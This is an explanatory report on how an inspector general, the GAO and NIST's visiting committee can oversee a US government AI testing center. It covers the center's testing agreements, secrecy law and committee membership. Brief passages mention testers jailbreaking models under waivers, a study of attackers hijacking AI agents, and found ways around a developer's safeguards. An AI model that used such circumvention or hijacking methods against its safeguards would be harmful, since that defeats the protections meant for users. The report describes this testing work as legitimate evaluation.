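# Oversight of the US government's AI testing center by its visiting committee, inspector general and the Government Accountability Office

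## The testing center and the three bodies that can examine it

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small US government unit that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, including models that companies provide under voluntary agreements. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The center started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in the second half of 2026. Three older outside bodies can examine it: the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an advisory panel that NIST must have by law; the Commerce Department's inspector general, who audits and investigates the department; and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which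 audits for Congress.

### What the center tests, and with whose permission

NIST (2026) described the testing work to the visiting committee in slides dated 27 March. The center uses automated tests to measure how well a model writes software, reasons and does mathematics. It also works with other agencies to check whether a model has skills in hacking, chemistry or biology that could help an attacker. It chairs a task force for this work, whose members include the National Security Agency and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense. The center also studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user in other software. Its staff built a replica of Google's office suite, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and studied how easily an attacker could hijack an agent working inside it.

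The center cannot require developers to submit models for any of these tests. NIST describes itself as non-regulatory on its *Our Leadership Team* page. President Trump's executive order on the subject asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

Without a developer's help, the center can test only what anyone can obtain, such as open-weight models, whose numerical parameters are free to download. One of its recent assessments, listed on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The center can test an unreleased closed American model only if the developer agrees to provide it. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships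 With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for testing both before and after release.

### Three names, one mandate and a run of directors

According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the US government announced the institute at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

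The same statement set out the center's mandate. The center is to serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. Its tasks are:

- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
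- to assess American and foreign systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
- to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
- to coordinate evaluation methods and tests with other agencies, including the intelligence community;
- to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

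The last task sits awkwardly beside the others. An office that examines American developers' models also has to argue their case against foreign regulators.

The center's second renaming was done with less ceremony. News reports still used the name CAISI in late July 2026, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used CAISSI on 12 October. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general topic page on AI, already had that title by 30 September, which suggests the center's new name is part of a wider change in vocabulary. The mandate barely changed, and the center's current page repeats the 2025 statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

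Leadership has been much less steady. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Burns started on a Monday and was forced out by the White House that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said that officials objected to Burns's time at Anthropic, which was then in open conflict with the administration. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version, in which the Commerce Department changed its mind while Burns was still in onboarding. The accounts roughly agree on the timing, if onboarding means the first days in the job. They differ on who made the decision, which affects how far the center's leadership appears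 to depend on the White House.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, took over in late April and resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST director on 30 June, then also became the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to Garance Burke of the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

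### Where the center stands in the government

Burke's article calls the center "an independent division of the Commerce Department". This description of its formal position is wrong, or at least very loose. The 2025 statement said the center "will continue to operate within NIST", and no later announcement has reversed this. NIST requests the center's money in its own budget and issues the center's documents. For example, a notice in NIST's news listing invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft from "NIST CAISSI". Burke's article itself calls NIST the center's "parent institute" and notes that NIST's head is also acting director.

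The center is hard to find in the official structure. The departmental order that lays out NIST's organization, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020), is older than the center and so does not list it. Neither of the two organization charts in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows the center, although one of them depicts a reorganization that Congress heard about only in April 2026. The center also has no founding statute, though a House committee drafted a bill in June 2026 to give it one. It is best described, then, as a program inside NIST, under the NIST director, who runs the agency within guidelines that the Secretary of Commerce sets. The center's position rests on a Secretary's announcement, so a Secretary can also change it.

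The center's formal position in government determines which outside bodies can examine it. The visiting committee advises on NIST, so it would no longer cover work that moved out of NIST. The inspector general covers the Commerce Department and would largely lose oversight of work that moved out of the department. Reports in autumn 2026 that some of the center's officials would answer to the White House therefore bear on oversight as well as policy.

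### Budget and staff

Burke puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Other published figures range from $11 million to $56 million, mostly because they cover different things.

The $10 million comes from the spending agreement for fiscal year 2026 and is a ceiling. According to the agreement's explanatory statement, as quoted by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to $10,000,000" was for expanding that work through the center. NIST's budget submission lists $56 million for all its AI work in 2026, including the center's, and an existing base of $11 million for the center.

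The larger figures for the center itself are requests, not money it already had. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress for a further $16 million, which would bring the center to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation two NIST officials gave to the visiting committee in June, lists the total as $28 million. The totals probably differ because they measure the increase from different starting points. NIST's whole AI budget would rise to $73 million, which is $17 million above the amount Congress enacted for 2026 but $16 million above that amount after adjustment for inflation.

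The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* describes a separate $10 million investment in NIST's AI testing tools. The investment began in July 2024 and is a one-time award from a federal technology fund.

Staff numbers are less precise. The budget submission counts 93 positions for all of NIST's AI work in 2026, so the center's own permanent staff must be smaller than that. The requested increase would add 34 positions, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work, on salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000. As a measure of results, NIST offered Congress the number of test reports it publishes on frontier models (the most capable ones). It projected eight reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without. This measure gives the center a reason to publish but doesn't measure how frank the reports are. ABC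 News reported that by November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research altogether.

### Capture, and five places where it could start

Capture means that a public body comes to serve the interests of the companies it deals with. It can happen without bribery. Officials may soften a finding because they need the company's help next month, or may come to see a problem as the company's engineers do because they talk to those engineers all day.

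Any agency that works closely with an industry runs this risk, but the center has less protection against it than most. Burke compares the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. A carmaker that dislikes its score cannot keep a car that is on sale out of the next test, but a developer that dislikes the center's conduct can decline to share its next model before release. The center then cannot test the model until the public has it too. Both sides know this when they discuss a test plan or a draft report.

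Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. A favorable result helps a developer only if people trust the tester, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. But this interest only partly protects the center, since a developer gains most from a tester that looks strict in public and is accommodating in private. Critics in Burke's article worry that the center could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, though they do not identify any finding that the center changed.

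The White House can also put pressure on the center, and that pressure can push the other way. Burns lost the directorship over ties to a developer that the administration disliked. An outside examiner looking for capture would have to distinguish the two kinds of influence, because either could lead to a muted report.

A developer could influence the center at five points of contact.

1. The terms of the testing agreement. A company that is free to walk away can bargain over what the center may see, when it may see it and what it must keep confidential. The 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on earlier partnerships whose terms, CDO Magazine reported, the parties had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. The Secretary prompted that round, but once a text is open both sides can ask for changes.

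2. The conduct of the tests. Testers need to "jailbreak" a model, that is, to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and a developer's terms of service can stand in the way. The slides from NIST therefore list a waiver of those terms among the things that agreements with developers provide. A developer that grants a waiver could also narrow it, for instance to certain methods or to one version of the model.

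3. The wording and release of findings. In 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on new Anthropic models over their hacking capabilities and lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, recounts. That is a government verdict in a developer's press statement. The agreements provide for confidential sharing of results, so a reader has no way to compare such a sentence with the test behind it unless the center publishes.

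4. Staff interests and job moves. Many of the people best able to test advanced models learned to do so at the companies that build them. Burns is the obvious example, having worked at two of the developers whose models the center might test. Such a person may still own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it, and may also be the one most likely to notice when a developer's account of its model does not add up.

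5. Resources that developers supply. The center obtains private benchmarks (test sets that their owners keep unpublished) and proprietary data on the spread of AI through research and data-sharing agreements. One partner is Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to developers. More than 290 organizations, developers among them, take part through a NIST consortium. On $10 million a year the center would struggle to replace what these partners give it, and it could lose access if relations soured.

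### The three outside bodies

Outsiders' ability to detect influence at these points depends first on their access to records. An access power is a legal right to obtain them. A body without this power can ask for records, but the agency may refuse or choose which ones to show.

| Body | Who appoints it | Whom it reports to | Access power | Can it compel a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting committee | The NIST director appoints the members | The NIST director; also the Secretary of Commerce, in an annual report that goes on to Congress | No | No, it advises |
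| Inspector general | The President, with Senate confirmation | The Secretary of Commerce and Congress | Yes, to the department's records | No, it recommends, and refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department |
| GAO | The President appoints its head, with Senate confirmation, after a congressional commission suggests names | Congress | Yes, to federal agencies' records | No, it recommends |

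The visiting committee has the closest regular contact with the center but the weakest position. The NIST director appoints its members and has also run the center since July 2026. The inspector general and GAO have less regular contact with the center and can insist on seeing documents, but neither can order it to rewrite an agreement or release a report. NIST's annual budget submission to Congress does include an exhibit on how far the agency has carried out their recommendations.

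## The center's agreements with AI developers and who may read them

What an outside body can learn about the center depends on what its files contain and which laws restrict access to them. The testing agreements affect both, because they set what a developer hands over and include promises about who else will see it.

### The known agreements

NIST has announced testing agreements with five developers. It described them in press releases and does not appear to have published the text of any.

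- Anthropic and OpenAI, 29 August 2024. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agency described a memorandum of understanding with each company. The memoranda set out how the center would get access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The center also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, together with its British counterpart.
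- Renegotiated partnerships, some time before May 2026. Besides the Commerce Secretary's directives, the new terms had to reflect the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy program of July 2025. The renegotiation most likely covered the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the only earlier ones that NIST is known to have announced. NIST gave no date and did not describe the changes.
- Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these provide for "targeted research" as well as testing before and after release. They also allow for testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST did not name their legal form.

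NIST has not disclosed the terms that would reveal the most about a developer's influence: whether the developer sees a draft report, whether it can delay or veto publication, and how long the center may keep test data. The agency's March 2026 slides add only two details, the waiver of terms of service and the confidential sharing of results.

The center may have other agreements. NIST's AI news listing omits even the May 2026 agreements, and elsewhere NIST refers only to voluntary agreements with "multiple developers".

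Cooperation can also grow without a public announcement from the government. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that the company had recently expanded its partnership with the center. The work had begun with tests for dangerous skills in OpenAI's models and now included a search for security flaws in its products. NIST's notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), followed about two weeks later. It is three short paragraphs long and refers readers to the two companies' blogs for the results, so the public learned the center's findings from the companies it had tested.

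By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not yet released. NIST's budget submission projected four published test reports for 2027 if the center received no extra money. So even before the center stopped publishing its research, most of its evaluations probably produced nothing the public could read.

### Two other documents from 2026

The White House produced two further voluntary arrangements in 2026 that are easy to confuse with the center's agreements.

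The executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These agencies then had to design a framework under which developers may give the government early access to the most capable models for up to 30 days. The order promises developers confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property, in a passage quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). It also says it should not be read as creating mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

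*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the framework was ready on time. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the White House had not released the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. Developers may therefore be dealing with the government under two sets of unpublished terms. Agencies outside the Commerce Department largely produced the second set, the framework, so it is mostly beyond the reach of the department's inspector general.

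The second arrangement is public. It is a set of voluntary safety commitments called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump published on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the center but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed but have no announced testing agreement. ABC News reported that, by early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

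### Memorandum or CRADA

Two agreements that the center signed in March 2026 with partners other than developers show why the legal form matters.

On 18 March NIST announced a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. The center will help GSA test the AI tools on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt such tools, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* lists common benchmarks, guidelines and checklists among the planned products. Both parties are federal agencies, so neither is a company sharing its own secrets. A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what the parties intend to do. No general statute sets out what it must contain, and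 it may or may not be legally binding.

Nine days later the center announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing on other people's data without taking possession of it. The two will study how to test an AI system when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists intellectual property, data protection and national security as possible reasons for confidentiality. Unlike a memorandum, a CRADA is subject to rules set by Congress, including rules on secrecy.

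The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are called memorandums, like the one with GSA, but like the OpenMined deal they are between a federal laboratory and an outside organization. The statute defines a CRADA as "any agreement" between a federal laboratory and a non-federal party in which both contribute resources to specified research, so a memorandum in which the center contributes staff and a developer contributes a model could be a CRADA despite its name. If it is, the developer gets the statute's protections; otherwise, the developer has to rely on general trade secret laws and the promises in the memorandum. NIST could settle the question by naming the legal basis of its testing agreements.

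### What the CRADA statute allows and protects

The statute is section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code. Congress passed it in 1986 to help move inventions from federal laboratories into industry, and AI testing is a recent and slightly unusual use of it. The official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, includes amendments up to December 2024. PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, a copy updated in April 2026, has the same wording in every provision described here, but it omits any changes made by the defense authorization act for 2026.

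The statute lets an agency authorize the director of a laboratory it runs to sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The agency's head can reserve the right to reject an agreement or require changes within 30 days, and must explain either decision to the laboratory in writing. The agency must keep a record of all its CRADAs. An auditor could reasonably start by requesting that record, but it need not include testing agreements that NIST does not treat as CRADAs.

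The government may provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, with or without charge, but it may not give the partner money. The partner may provide the same things, as well as money. The laboratory may keep and spend that money, including to hire people for the project outside the agency's normal limits on staff numbers.

The ban on federal payments stops a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) from becoming a subsidy to a developer, but the statute allows the developer to pay the government, including for the salaries of the people who test its model. NIST has not mentioned any such payment in its announcements. A center with a budget of $10 million could be tempted by the option, and an auditor would want to know whether it had been used.

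The statute also gives the partner the option of an exclusive license to any invention a laboratory employee makes under the agreement, within a field the two sides agreed on beforehand. The government keeps a license for its own use. For example, if the center's staff devised a patentable way to detect a hijacked AI agent while working with a developer under a CRADA, the developer could claim exclusive commercial rights in the agreed field, and its competitors might be unable to use the method.

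The conflict-of-interest provisions require an agency that uses CRADAs to review its standards of conduct and make sure they cover the conflicts likely to arise. The statute's main example is a current or former employee who negotiates an agreement with the agency. If the agency cannot resolve a conflict under existing law, it must send proposed changes to the law to the congressional committees that oversee it. The provisions do not themselves bar anyone from a negotiation or require anyone to sell shares, so any such duty has to come from general ethics law or the agency's own rules.

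Under one of two secrecy rules, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner. This ban has no time limit.

Under the other rule, which covers results, the laboratory's director "may" protect information from the research for up to five years after it is developed, if it would have been confidential had the partner supplied it. The protection can include exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. It can cover findings by the center's staff alone as well as joint results. Since 2021 an agency has been able to extend the period to as much as 30 years for information that needs longer "to reach commercialization", such as nuclear technology, the statute's example. The extension would be hard to justify for a list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, because such a list is not a product on its way to market.

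The statute allows the five-year protection but does not require it. For the center, the decision belongs to the NIST director, who has also run the center since July 2026. A developer that dislikes a finding can ask the director to protect it for the full five years, and under this statute the director could agree without giving the public a reason.

### Trade secrets, freedom of information and classification

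Three other sets of rules apply whether or not an agreement is a CRADA.

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business data without legal authority. An employee who does so can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Prosecutions are rare, but an employee who is unsure about a document still has reason to withhold it. The ban covers only disclosures "not authorized by law", so an employee may give a file to an auditor who has a legal right to it.

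Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least when the owner normally keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement is such a promise. When the exemption applies, the Trade Secrets Act usually prohibits NIST from choosing to release the information anyway.

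The exemption covers only information "obtained from a person", and the center's own test results do not come from the company. A federal court in New York took that view in 1969, after the publisher of *Consumer Reports* sued for the results of the Veterans Administration's hearing aid tests. By the same reasoning, the center's own scores would fall outside the exemption unless they revealed information the developer had supplied. Under the five-year rule for CRADAs, however, the center can withhold those scores. A developer that expects unwelcome results therefore has a good reason to prefer a CRADA to a memorandum.

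A protected document is rarely entirely secret, because the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Before it releases a company's information, it normally has to notify the company, which can object and, if that fails, sue to stop the release.

Classification protects the government's interests rather than the company's. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), an authorized official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. The information must also fall into one of the order's categories, such as weaknesses in important infrastructure or the development of weapons of mass destruction. To read it, a person must have a security clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for official work. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or spare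 an agency embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly check whether officials obeyed because they cannot see the documents.

In 2025 the Commerce Department assigned the center to lead "unclassified evaluations". The May 2026 agreements provide for classified settings, which suggests that more of the center's work now falls under these rules.

### One test report, from developer to center

A hypothetical case shows how the rules combine. A developer, Alder, plans to release a model and signs a CRADA with the center. Alder has already run hacking tests and keeps the notes on its own servers. It gives the center a confidential technical description of the model and access to a version without safeguards.

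The center's staff give the model 200 hacking tasks, and it completes 61. They also find a way around the safeguards that Alder plans to ship. Alder comments on their draft, and officials classify a passage that describes a flaw in software used by power companies. The center then publishes a two-page summary.

| Document | The public | An outside adviser | An auditor | A congressional committee |
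|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's own test notes, at the company | No | No | The inspector general may subpoena them if an audit needs them; GAO generally has no right to them | Yes, by subpoena |
| The technical description that Alder sent | No | Only if NIST can lawfully share it and chooses to | Yes | Yes, if the committee asks and the administration does not resist |
| The draft report and Alder's comments | Generally no | Only if NIST can lawfully share them and chooses to | Yes | As above, though agencies often resist giving up drafts |
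| The classified passage | No | Only with a clearance and a need to know | Yes, for staff with clearances | Members, and staff with clearances, under security rules |
| The full final report | The summary; the rest on request, minus exempt parts | The summary; more if NIST can lawfully share it and chooses to | Yes | Yes, apart from any part that the administration withholds |

The draft is the most revealing document for detecting capture. For example, the center's staff might first write that the safeguards "fail against a moderately skilled attacker", then change this to "could be strengthened further" in the public summary. The staff may have had a good technical reason for the change, or Alder may have talked them into it. The public sees only the summary, but an auditor can compare both versions with Alder's comments and ask the staff why the wording changed.

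An adviser on the visiting committee would probably never know that an earlier phrase had existed, because the committee sees only what NIST decides to show it. NIST has a reason to be careful, since the public can read any papers an agency gives to a federal advisory committee unless a freedom-of-information exemption covers them.

The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not justify withholding information from Congress, and a committee can back a request with a subpoena, though in practice its chair controls that power. A minority-party member who writes to NIST alone can ask for the draft but cannot compel anyone to send it, and the administration may treat the letter much like a request from the public. Even a committee may have to negotiate for months, because presidents of both parties have claimed a right to keep some internal deliberations private.

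The CRADA protection for the center's results runs out five years after the tests. A member of the public who requested the figure of 61 tasks out of 200 would then have a better chance of getting it, though the model would be long out of use. The technical description would still be off limits, because the ban on disclosing what Alder supplied has no end date.

### How far the case for secrecy goes

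Developers cooperate by choice, so they can share less after a leak or if they expect their material to become public. NIST notes that developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, which a criminal would value more than the public versions. A technical description could also help a competitor.

The findings can be dangerous too, since a good report on how to defeat a safeguard also shows readers how to do it. How long this justifies secrecy depends on whether the developer can fix the problem. The center's staff found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent product in 2025 and reported them at once. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, which removed most of the reason for secrecy, and later published an account of the work. Findings stay dangerous for much longer when a trick works on many companies' models, or on an open-weight model that people have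 already downloaded, because no single developer can stop it from working.

Both arguments concern readers who might compete with a developer or attack its systems. An auditor has no business reason to do either and has a legal duty of secrecy. GAO's staff, for example, face the same penalties for a leak as staff at the agency that supplied the record. An auditor can also report on how the center behaved without revealing findings that an attacker could use. For example, it could tell Congress that the center removed a finding after the developer objected and recorded no technical reason for doing so.

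Auditors do not need a developer's consent either, because a testing agreement between an agency and a company cannot cancel a right of access that Congress gave to someone else. The CRADA statute does not mention inspectors general or GAO, so its secrecy rules do not expressly limit their access. A developer that signs a testing agreement has in effect already accepted that auditors may read the file. This makes audits less likely to drive developers away, though a developer that had never considered the possibility might still react badly to the first audit.

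A developer could reasonably worry more about a congressional hearing than about an audit, because members of Congress answer to voters and donors, and the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate. A committee can reduce the risk of disclosure by reading sensitive files in a secure room, or by asking GAO to read them and report back.

The reply to the case for secrecy is weakest when the records never reach the government. The methods that the center is studying with OpenMined are meant to let a tester measure a system without holding the model or the data, which is good for security and would reassure developers. But if Alder ran the center's tests on its own servers and sent back only the score, the center's files would contain nothing else about the results. GAO could read the score but would usually have no right to the logs behind it. The inspector general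 could subpoena the logs if Alder had kept them.

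## The visiting committee: how it is chosen, what it is told and what it recommends

The visiting committee cannot demand any of these files, so its oversight depends a good deal on whether its members understand AI well enough to ask NIST useful questions. Congress specified who may sit on the committee and left most other decisions to NIST.

### The law and the charter

Congress first gave NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, a visiting committee in 1901. The present committee dates from a 1988 trade law, which Congress amended in 2007 and 2017, according to the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *2022 Annual Report* (2023).

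The committee's legal basis is section 278 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology*. Under the current text, the NIST director appoints at least nine members, and a majority must come from US industry. Members must be eminent in a field such as business, research, engineering, labor or education, and they cannot be federal employees. Together they should represent a cross-section of older and newer industries. They serve three-year terms.

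Before 2017 the law required 15 members, at least ten of them from industry. The legal minimum of industry members has therefore fallen to five.

NIST's *VCAT Charter*, as posted on the agency's website, still gives the old figures. The Commerce Department filed it in January 2014 for two years, so some procedural details may have changed. Under the charter, the committee meets at least twice a year and reviews NIST's general policy, organization, budget and programs. It also writes an annual report, due within 30 days after the President sends Congress a budget request. The report goes through the NIST director to the Secretary of Commerce, who submits it to Congress. It should deal mainly with policy, identify NIST research that could help American industry compete, and comment on the agency's planning documents.

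These duties don't require the committee to examine an agreement with a company or check how staff ran a test. Congress wanted a source of business advice, and the charter calls the committee NIST's "private sector policy adviser", so it would be unfair to fault it for not acting as a watchdog. But its remit covers NIST's programs and organization, so members can review the center whenever they like.

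The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs most outside panels that advise federal agencies, adds rules on procedure. An agency must announce meetings in advance, normally at least 15 days before, and hold them in public unless it has a legal ground for closing them. It must keep complete and accurate minutes of what members discussed and concluded. A federal official must approve every agenda and attend every meeting.

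The act also calls for a balance of views among members and for safeguards against undue influence by special interests or the appointing official. These requirements are hard to enforce, and some judges have concluded that "balance" is too vague for a court to apply.

### What the director controls

Under the charter, members serve at the NIST director's discretion. The director's office supplies the committee's staff, and the director appoints the official who approves its meetings and prepares its agendas. In 2014 the department put the cost of running the committee at $172,700 a year, including the equivalent of 1.1 full-time staff, which is enough to organize meetings but leaves little for research.

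Many federal advisory committees work in a similar way, and a director who wants frank advice has good reason to appoint frank people. Members also have some independence. They are unpaid and have careers elsewhere, so they lose little if a director drops them. They elect their own chair, and a third of them can request an extra meeting in writing. Most usefully, the law (official text on govinfo) lets the committee send additional reports on specific policy matters to the Secretary and Congress whenever it sees fit.

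If four of the present 11 members wanted to know whether developers see drafts of the center's reports, they could request a meeting on the subject. NIST would prepare the agenda and choose the speaker, who might bring the text of an agreement or just show a slide. The members could not insist on seeing the text. But if they found the answer evasive, they could persuade the committee to tell Congress, in a special report, that it had asked and NIST had declined to say. GAO or a congressional committee could then demand the document. Such a report is the strongest step the visiting committee could take over the center, and it does not appear to have issued one.

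Now that Arvind Raman runs the center as well as NIST, he can choose and replace the people who review his own program.

### The case for and against members from industry

People who work at technology companies know things that an academic or a career official may not. A chip engineer could ask whether the center had enough computing power to test a model properly. Someone who has managed software releases could ask whether the center tested the same version that the developer later sold. Companies also use NIST's measurements and standards every day, and they notice when the work is slow or irrelevant.

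Members may share the outlook of the companies the center deals with, even when they have no money at stake. A member who has signed confidentiality agreements for 30 years may see nothing odd in a testing agreement that keeps the results secret. Members who hope their employers will work with NIST also have a reason to avoid criticizing it.

Industry members also make it harder for NIST to be open with the committee. Their employers often compete with the developers whose secrets NIST has promised to keep. The more closely members are involved in AI, the more reason NIST has to show them only general slides.

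In October 2024, for example, NIST could hardly have shared Anthropic's and OpenAI's technical files with the committee, because two of its members worked for companies that competed with both developers. Vinton Cerf, a Google vice president, served his second period on the committee from 2018 to 2024, and Jason Matusow of Microsoft served from 2022 to 2025, according to NIST's list of members since 1988. NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, October 29, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024) lists both men as attending. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed their testing agreements two months earlier. Google had also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

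NIST's *Minutes, June 10-11, 2025* (2025) show that Matusow chaired the committee's meeting on those dates, a week after the Commerce Secretary renamed the center and rewrote its mandate. Microsoft signed its own testing agreement in May 2026, about eight months after Matusow's term ended.

### The members in 2026

No current member works for any of the five developers with announced testing agreements. The posts and dates below come from NIST's *VCAT Member Biographies*, updated on 1 December 2026.

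| Member | Main post | Term ends | Connection to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Broz | IBM, quantum computing | December 2027 | IBM builds AI models of its own but has no announced testing agreement |
| Gaurab Chakrabarti | Chief executive of Solugen, a chemicals company | December 2027 | None apparent |
| Robert Chau | AMD, chip technology | November 2029 | AMD sells AI chips to developers, including OpenAI |
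| Stanley Cheung | North Carolina State University | September 2028 | None apparent |
| Glenn Fox | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | April 2027 | None apparent |
| Michael Holland (chair) | University of Pittsburgh | October 2027 | None apparent |
| Suzanne Huelster | Lockheed Martin, a defense company | October 2029 | None apparent |
| Donald Landry | Columbia University | February 2029 | None apparent |
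| Stefan Leichenauer | SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company | April 2029 | SandboxAQ began as a team inside Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind |
| Jacqueline Meszaros | Retired from federal science agencies | December 2027 | None apparent |
| Cherry Murray (vice chair) | Professor emerita, Harvard University | April 2027 | None apparent |

Chau has the closest commercial link to a developer with a testing agreement. He leads long-range technology strategy for AI and high-performance computing at AMD, which gains when developers buy more chips. He therefore has more of an interest in the industry's growth than in the result of any one test.

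Five of the 11 members work mainly for companies, one short of a majority. Landry could be counted as a sixth industry member because he founded a listed drug company and sits on the board of another business, but his main post is at a university. NIST does not state which members it counts as coming from industry.

The committee was recently further from having a majority of members from industry. NIST's *VCAT Current Membership* (2009), last updated in April 2025, lists nine members, of whom three worked for companies and a fourth had retired from one. At the March 2026 meeting, Broz was the only one of the nine members present who worked mainly for a company. The others came from universities or government science, or were retired.

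In the spring of 2026, when the center was negotiating with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the committee's lack of AI expertise was probably a bigger weakness than any loyalty to developers. Its members in March included physicists, chemists and engineers, but judging by their published biographies, none of them built or tested large AI models for a living.

The newer appointments add more industry members. If their terms are the usual three years, Leichenauer joined in April 2026, Huelster in October and Chau around early December. Raman was already running both NIST and the center when Huelster and Chau joined.

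### Ethics rules and recusal

The charter makes members "special government employees", a legal category for people who work for the government part-time or for a short period. They must follow somewhat lighter versions of most of the ethics rules for regular officials. Advisers in this category commonly have to file an annual financial disclosure, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Seeks Brainiacs for AI and Quake Safety Committees, No Lobbyists*, which summarizes NIST's standing call for committee members. The form is confidential, so the public cannot check whether a member owns shares in a developer.

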